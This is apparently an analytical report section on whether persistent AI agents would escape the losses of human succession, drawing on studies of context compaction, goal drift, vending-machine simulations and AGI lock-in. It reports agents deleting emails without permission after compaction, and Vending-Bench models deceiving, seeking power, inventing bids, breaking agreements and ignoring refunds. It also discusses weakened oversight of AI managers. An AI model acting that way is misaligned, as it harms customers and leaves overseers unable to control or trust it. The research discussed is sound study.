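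Modern families can share a firm's income among heirs without splitting up control. A founder can put her shares in a trust, whose trustees manage them for her descendants under rules she sets. The heirs receive dividends but usually can't sell the shares. English law traditionally limited how long such a trust could last, but some American states now let it continue indefinitely.

Shares with extra votes let a family sell most of a company without losing control. If the family's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, a family with 10% of the shares has nearly 53% of the votes. It can control a $1 billion company with a $100 million stake.

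A foundation does not need heirs. The Danish brewer J. C. Jacobsen left his brewery, Carlsberg, to a foundation he had created, and it still controls the company. No individual owns the foundation's shares, so nobody can divide them among grandchildren.

Families can also keep ownership and hire someone else to run the business. The company's performance then no longer depends on the heirs' ability, but the family faces the supervision problem that Burkart and colleagues describe. Companies run this way did well in Barontini and Caprio's European sample.

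### Organisations that outlast their leaders

These devices work by moving power from a person to something that doesn't die. Offices, corporations and churches do this on a larger scale. A new president immediately has the same legal powers as the last one. When a chief executive dies, the company still owns its factories, and its customers still owe it money. The Catholic Church has had more than 260 popes, most of them unrelated to their predecessors, and priestly celibacy helps keep its property from passing to the clergy's children.

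A successor in such an organisation can therefore start with what his predecessors accumulated and add to it. He still has to build his own reputation and alliances, and he may be less able than they were, but he doesn't have to recreate the army, the patents or the tax system. When a young startup depends on its founder, much less passes to the successor.

A family can lose power while the organisation it led remains powerful, as the decline of monarchy shows. According to Van Coppenolle and Smith, monarchs headed about three-quarters of the world's states in the eighteenth century and fewer than a tenth by the 1980s. Many of the states they had ruled continued under elected governments, with larger budgets and more officials than any eighteenth-century king had.

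But the person in charge may have less freedom than the founder had. Trustees must follow the terms of the trust, and presidents share power with courts and legislatures. An organisation can also keep its power while abandoning its founder's aims.

### Gradual decline or sudden loss

At each hand-off, every family could lose part of its power, or some families could lose all of it while others lose none. If every family lost 30% of its power each time, all of them would have about 17% of their original power left after five hand-offs. If each family instead had a 30% chance of losing everything each time, about 17% of families would still have all their power and the rest would have none. The average would be the same in both cases.

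Personal wealth is closer to the first pattern, because division and tax reduce each heir's share even when nobody makes a mistake. Elected office is closer to the second. Most American legislators have no relative follow them into Congress, but an heir who wins a seat has the same vote as any other member, and the family may later win more offices. Control of a company can also pass intact for generations and then end in a single sale.

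Power doesn't have to shrink each time a family passes it on. It shrinks most reliably when it consists of an individual's wealth, or of skills and relationships that only one person has, and least when it belongs to an office or organisation with an accepted way of choosing the next leader.

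## Whether a persistent AI agent would avoid the losses of succession

The founder of a company or state eventually has to hand over to someone else. A persistent AI agent, meaning an AI system that keeps its goals, knowledge and control over time without being replaced by another agent, would not have to. Nobody has yet observed one running an organisation for decades, so the evidence consists of arguments about future systems and tests of recent agents on much shorter tasks.

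### The argument from persistence

The argument has four steps:

1. People build up wealth and power over a career, and death or retirement interrupts them.
2. Their successors differ from them in ability, motive and knowledge, so some of the power disappears at each hand-off.
3. An AI agent could keep running, or its owner could copy it, with its ability, motives and knowledge intact.
4. The limits on human dynasties may therefore not apply to AI agents.

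Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, apply this reasoning to governments. An authoritarian regime has a succession problem because the next leader may want different things. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would not age. If its owners stored copies in many places, accidents and assassins couldn't destroy it. They conclude that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, though they do not predict that anyone will build one.

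Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) makes a similar case about companies, arguing that people overlook how much AIs would gain from being easy to copy and merge. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why exceptional corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer is that they are made of people, whom nobody can copy. A firm staffed by AI could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, including their tacit knowledge. In Patel's example, copies of an AI chief executive replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers. He gives only a 25% chance that firms of AGIs will work roughly like this.

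The evidence on heirs partly supports the second step. Successors differ in ability and effort, and these differences affect results. But most of the studies compare one kind of successor with another, so they measure the loss from choosing a poor successor rather than the loss from needing a successor at all. A firm can avoid much of the loss from a poor choice without AI, by hiring on merit.

The second loss from succession varies greatly between firms. Norwegian startups lost much of their sales when an entrepreneur died, while established Norwegian family firms became more profitable after a professional or an heir with outside experience took over. A persistent leader would have spared the startups that loss, but the established firms would have missed the gain. None of this evidence bears on the third step, which involves copying the leader, because nobody has ever copied a founder.

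### Copying compared with inheritance

Each child's ability depends partly on chance. In the earlier example, a founder whose ability was 2.5 standard deviations above average had a child with an expected ability of 1.0. An exact copy of an AI agent at 2.5 would also be at 2.5, as would a copy of that copy, so ability would not regress to the mean.

Copying doesn't preserve luck, though. In the version of the example where 2.5 measured the founder's success, ability accounted for 1.6 of it and luck for 0.9. Her child could expect 1.0 and a copy of her could expect 1.6, so copying would avoid 0.6 of the 1.5 drop, or 40%. Patel imagines 100 copies of an AI Elon Musk, each building a company in a different industry. If the original owed some of his success to luck, the average copy would do worse than he did.

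However, a firm could give an AI agent the same problem 100 times and count the successes. No family can test a founder this way, and the results would separate skill from luck much better than a single career does.

Running copies of an excellent AI manager also gives a shipping company no lead over competitors that can use the same model. Patel expects firms to compete more on private data and other intellectual property.

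The copies might not cooperate. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if someone copied a human brain into software, each copy might pursue its own happiness, much as cousins who inherit a company may want different things from it. They think designers could avoid this by building AI systems that care about a shared goal.

Copying knowledge is more complicated because an agent built on a language model keeps it in more than one place. Training stores general knowledge and skill in the model's weights, a file of numbers that anyone with access can copy exactly. But the agent also learns on the job, such as which customer pays late or why it abandoned a plan. In most current agents, the weights don't change during work, so this knowledge exists only in the text of the session and any files the agent has saved.

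A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills up, some of the text must be removed, even if the agent never stops running.

Patel's imagined central AI would avoid this by learning from everything its copies see. If that learning changes the model's weights, the result is no longer an exact copy of the original, and its goals could change along with its knowledge.

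### Hand-offs within a single agent

The usual way to free up space is compaction. The software that runs the agent has a model summarise the work so far, removes most or all of the old text, and continues from the summary. This is close to a succession. *RECAP* (2026), a study of how to train agents that work this way, instructs the model to write a "handoff summary for another agent".

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a hand-off disrupts the work. They collected 200 web-search, programming and office tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They then stopped a successful run partway and had one of 12 models condense the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent resumed from the summary, with only as many actions as the successful run had left. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by the best model,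 Claude Opus 5.

Those figures exaggerate the damage, because an agent that succeeds three times in a row can still fail the fourth time, and the limit on actions counts against any attempt slower than the original. The differences between kinds of task are more informative. The table gives the percentage of tasks finished, averaged across the 12 models where there was a summary.

| Share of the work done before the hand-off | Search, with summary | Programming, with summary | Programming, with files but no summary | Programming, with neither |
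|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 48.5 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 | 35.5 |
| 75% | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 | 15.6 |

In a search task, nearly all the progress is in the conversation, so a later hand-off puts more of it at risk. The code holds much of the progress in a programming task. An agent that took over three-quarters of the way through with only the files finished 72% of the programming tasks, and adding a summary raised this by 14 percentage points. Human successors have a similar advantage when taking over an established firm rather than a young startup.

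Some summaries left out what the agent had already done, so it repeated the work until it ran out of actions. Others presented a tentative finding as settled, and the agent stopped too early.

### Keeping the task but losing the rules

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied longer jobs, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding software from scratch. They varied how much text could build up before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At the lowest limit, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run.

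More frequent compaction made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can take in about a million tokens at once. The older GPT-5.3-Codex, which can take in fewer, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers when compaction was most frequent and about 0.60 when it was less frequent. The loss of performance therefore seems to have largely disappeared in newer models, at least on tasks where the work stays in files.

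The summaries were less reliable at keeping the rules. The software task had three: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The model writes each summary from the previous one, so a rule that drops out is unlikely to return. Results varied widely between models, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

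The same thing happened in 44 real programming sessions with human users. The summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) lists similar complaints from users that their agents revived rejected approaches or acted on plans still awaiting approval.

Lost rules do not cause every violation. In the software task, the agents that cheated began doing so before the first compaction, when no rules had yet been lost.

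Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, provide clearer evidence that losing instructions can do harm. They asked an agent using gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told to. In all 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterwards.

The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. Deletions occurred in 30 sessions, and the summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of them, which implies a violation rate of 37% without the instruction and 8% with it. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, violations fell from 30 sessions to 13.

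In a larger set of tests, only 17% of such instructions survived on average. This figure is too low for the best current models, because most of the summarising models were small and the average includes two cruder methods that kept almost nothing. The losses also seem fairly easy to reduce. When Wang and colleagues used a separate tool to list the user's instructions and attach the list to each summary, more than 90% survived.

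Other developers store important information outside the summary. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that keeps long-term knowledge in a separate archive and gives its coordinating agent a current task list after each compaction. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) proposes removing old material in a structured way instead of summarising it, and claims that an agent could then operate indefinitely without losing coherence. No finite test can establish that, but these methods make it less likely that a full context window will remain an obstacle to persistence.

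### Running a business for a simulated year

Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests agents over a much longer stretch of work. An agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each job is simple, but a run takes more than 20 million tokens. The models of early 2025 often failed to stay coherent, and their results varied widely between runs.

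Later models have done better. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Claude Opus 5 had set a record in the competitive version of the test, with an average final balance of $11,182 after a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* estimates that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000 in the version without competitors. The two figures are not directly comparable, since competitors take some of the customers.

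Progress has not been steady. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, sending roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepting prices about twice as high. Andon Labs, which runs the test, suspects that compaction was part of the cause. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7 and went through more than twice as many compactions. It did much better at a lower setting, but still worse than Opus 4.7, so lost memory probably isn't the whole explanation.

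An owner who replaced Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would have got a successor that was worse at business but better behaved. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices but showed none of the deception or power-seeking seen in several earlier Claude models. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the next model had moved back towards the earlier behaviour. Owners can avoid these changes by keeping the old model, but competitors who upgrade may then overtake them.

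### Whether the goals stay fixed

An agent can remember everything and still stop pursuing the goal it started with. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in a stock-trading simulation. They told an agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, then exposed it to news and emails that favoured the other goal. No stock suited both goals, so the agent's purchases showed which one it was following.

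They scored drift from 0 to 1, based on how much less the agent invested in line with its goal under pressure than without it. When a brief instruction told the agents to maximise profits, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more emphatic instruction greatly reduced drift, and the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. But all four models drifted to some extent.

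In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test over 30 simulated quarters with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 quarters, then had another model continue from its record for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Models that reasoned before acting resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, where the fund had spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did so. Many of the others put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones.

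This matters for a persistent agent because it reads a record of its past actions before it acts again. If it drifts once, reading that record may make it more likely to keep drifting, much as an heir trained inside the family firm may pick up his parents' mistakes. The evidence is still limited. Each stock-trading experiment had only ten runs, and early results from a simulated hospital suggest that the effect depends heavily on the setting. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

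The 30 quarters represent seven and a half years, but nobody retrained the models during that time, and the simulated world changed very little. So neither study shows whether an agent's goals would survive decades of new knowledge and circumstances.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that preventing changes in an agent's goals is a separate problem from storing them. An institution can make accidental changes to a file extremely rare by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ, but this doesn't stop an agent's goals from changing as it learns. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if the same is true of AI, new experience could alter its goals without any hardware fault. They still think an institution could probably prevent this drift, but they are less certain about that than about storage.

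Their main remedy for drift is to start a fresh copy of the original agent for each difficult decision. Fresh copies could also supervise agents with more experience, and several copies could hear the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. An institution very worried about drift could halt philosophical and technological progress so that its agents never faced a question they couldn't settle using their original values.

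But a fresh copy of an agent has its original goals because it has not been through the events that might have changed them. Suppose an agent has run a shipping company for 20 years. If the owner restores the version from the first day, it will have its original goals but know nothing about those years until someone briefs it. That briefing is another hand-off, and whoever prepares it has to decide what to leave out. The owner could avoid this by keeping the experienced version, but its goals may have changed.

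Dividing the work between experienced agents and new supervisors may be a good compromise, but it would create an institution with records and checks rather than a single agent that keeps everything.

An AI may not need to copy the founder's goals perfectly. As Finnveden and colleagues note, someone might prefer one imperfect transfer to an AI over a long series of imperfect transfers between human generations. Suppose an AI captures 80% of what a founder wanted and never changes, while each human generation passes on 90%. After three human hand-offs, only 73% would remain, so the AI would be more faithful. But a drift of just 1% a year, too small to notice in any one year, would reduce the AI's fidelity to 59% after 30 years, a larger loss than one human hand-off would cause.

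### Rigidity and lasting mistakes

The economist Robin Hanson objects that long-lived minds may become inflexible. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy of emulated human brains, he compares ageing minds to large software systems, which become harder to change with age. On this view, an agent could avoid death and still lose out to younger competitors that adapt more easily. On his blog, Hanson has also criticised the idea that AI could lock a society into one course. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* acknowledges that this idea is one of the weakest parts of its own argument about AI's importance.

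Current agents show small signs of rigidity. Opus 4.8 rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and built up a dozen overlapping notes. It also refused to lower the price of a Coke when sales stopped, and described this as "premium positioning". These mistakes could reflect poor management rather than rigidity, since Opus 4.7 did better.

Menon and colleagues ran a better test. They had a model pursue profits for 15 simulated quarters, then changed its instructions to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the reasoning version of Sonnet also adapted well. An agent's history can therefore make it slow to accept a new goal, though this varies by model.

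Software does not wear out. It becomes hard to change mainly because people keep adding to it, so an owner could keep an untouched copy of an agent and return to that. Branwen similarly attributes the ageing of corporations to their inability to replicate themselves. But old companies also have long contracts, awkward computer systems and customers who expect things to stay the same, and a firm run by AI would accumulate these too. Restoring an untouched copy would remove only the rigidity that had built up in the agent itself, and the agent would lose the experience it had gained since the copy was made.

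Copying also preserves mistakes. The founder of a chain of shops might wrongly believe that nobody will ever buy shoes online. The daughter who succeeds her may disagree, but if the founder were an AI, every copy would start with the same belief.

A vote among copies of an agent would not necessarily catch mistakes. If each of five copies had an independent 10% chance of making a mistake, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time, but if the mistake came from their shared training, all five would make it. Finnveden and colleagues propose voting only as a remedy for drift that is effectively random.

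Some family firms became more profitable or better managed after their leader left, which gives this objection some support. A change of leader gives a firm a chance to drop bad habits, and a persistent agent would need another way to do so. Patel answers that profits and losses would show when the firm's plans were wrong. But heirs face the same profits and losses, and some stay in charge for decades anyway.

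### Limits that do not depend on death

The last step of the argument assumes that succession is an important limit on power. Finnveden and colleagues themselves cite evidence against this. According to an analysis by Anders Sandberg, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Many regimes end in coups, revolutions or invasions. Hitler's regime, for example, ended after 12 years because Germany lost the Second World War.

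Corporations and foundations already outlast people, and none has taken over the world economy, so something besides mortality must limit them. A supporter of the argument could reply, with Branwen, that such organisations don't truly persist, because their people and aims keep changing. That is a fair point, but it implies that persistence would mainly help an agent keep its goals. It does less to explain how the agent would become more powerful than a well-run corporation.

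Competitors and courts can constrain a company even if its chief executive never dies. TechRepublic reports that in the vending test, Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored customers who were owed refunds. In a real market, those customers could complain to a regulator or shop elsewhere.

Patel doubts that one giant firm will inevitably absorb the economy, because a company that grows too large may lose touch with the market. But he expects shareholder oversight to weaken. AI managers would know almost everything about the business, while shareholders would know no more than they do now, so shareholders would find it harder to judge whether the managers were doing what they wanted.

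Finnveden and colleagues have a stronger reply. An institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could watch potential rivals and stop them from arming. It could also replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems, so nobody inside could stage a coup. If this worked, it would remove most of the causes that have ended past regimes, including ageing. But the argument assumes this dominance and doesn't explain how an agent would gain it while others could still resist.

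Before then, even an agent that never changes may still be affected by human succession, because people and organisations own today's AI agents. If the founder of a shipping company leaves an agent in charge, her daughter inherits the company and with it the right to give the agent new instructions or switch it off. The founder could try to prevent this by leaving the company to a foundation whose rules protect the agent's goals. But human trustees would have to interpret those rules, and the trustees would eventually need successors too.
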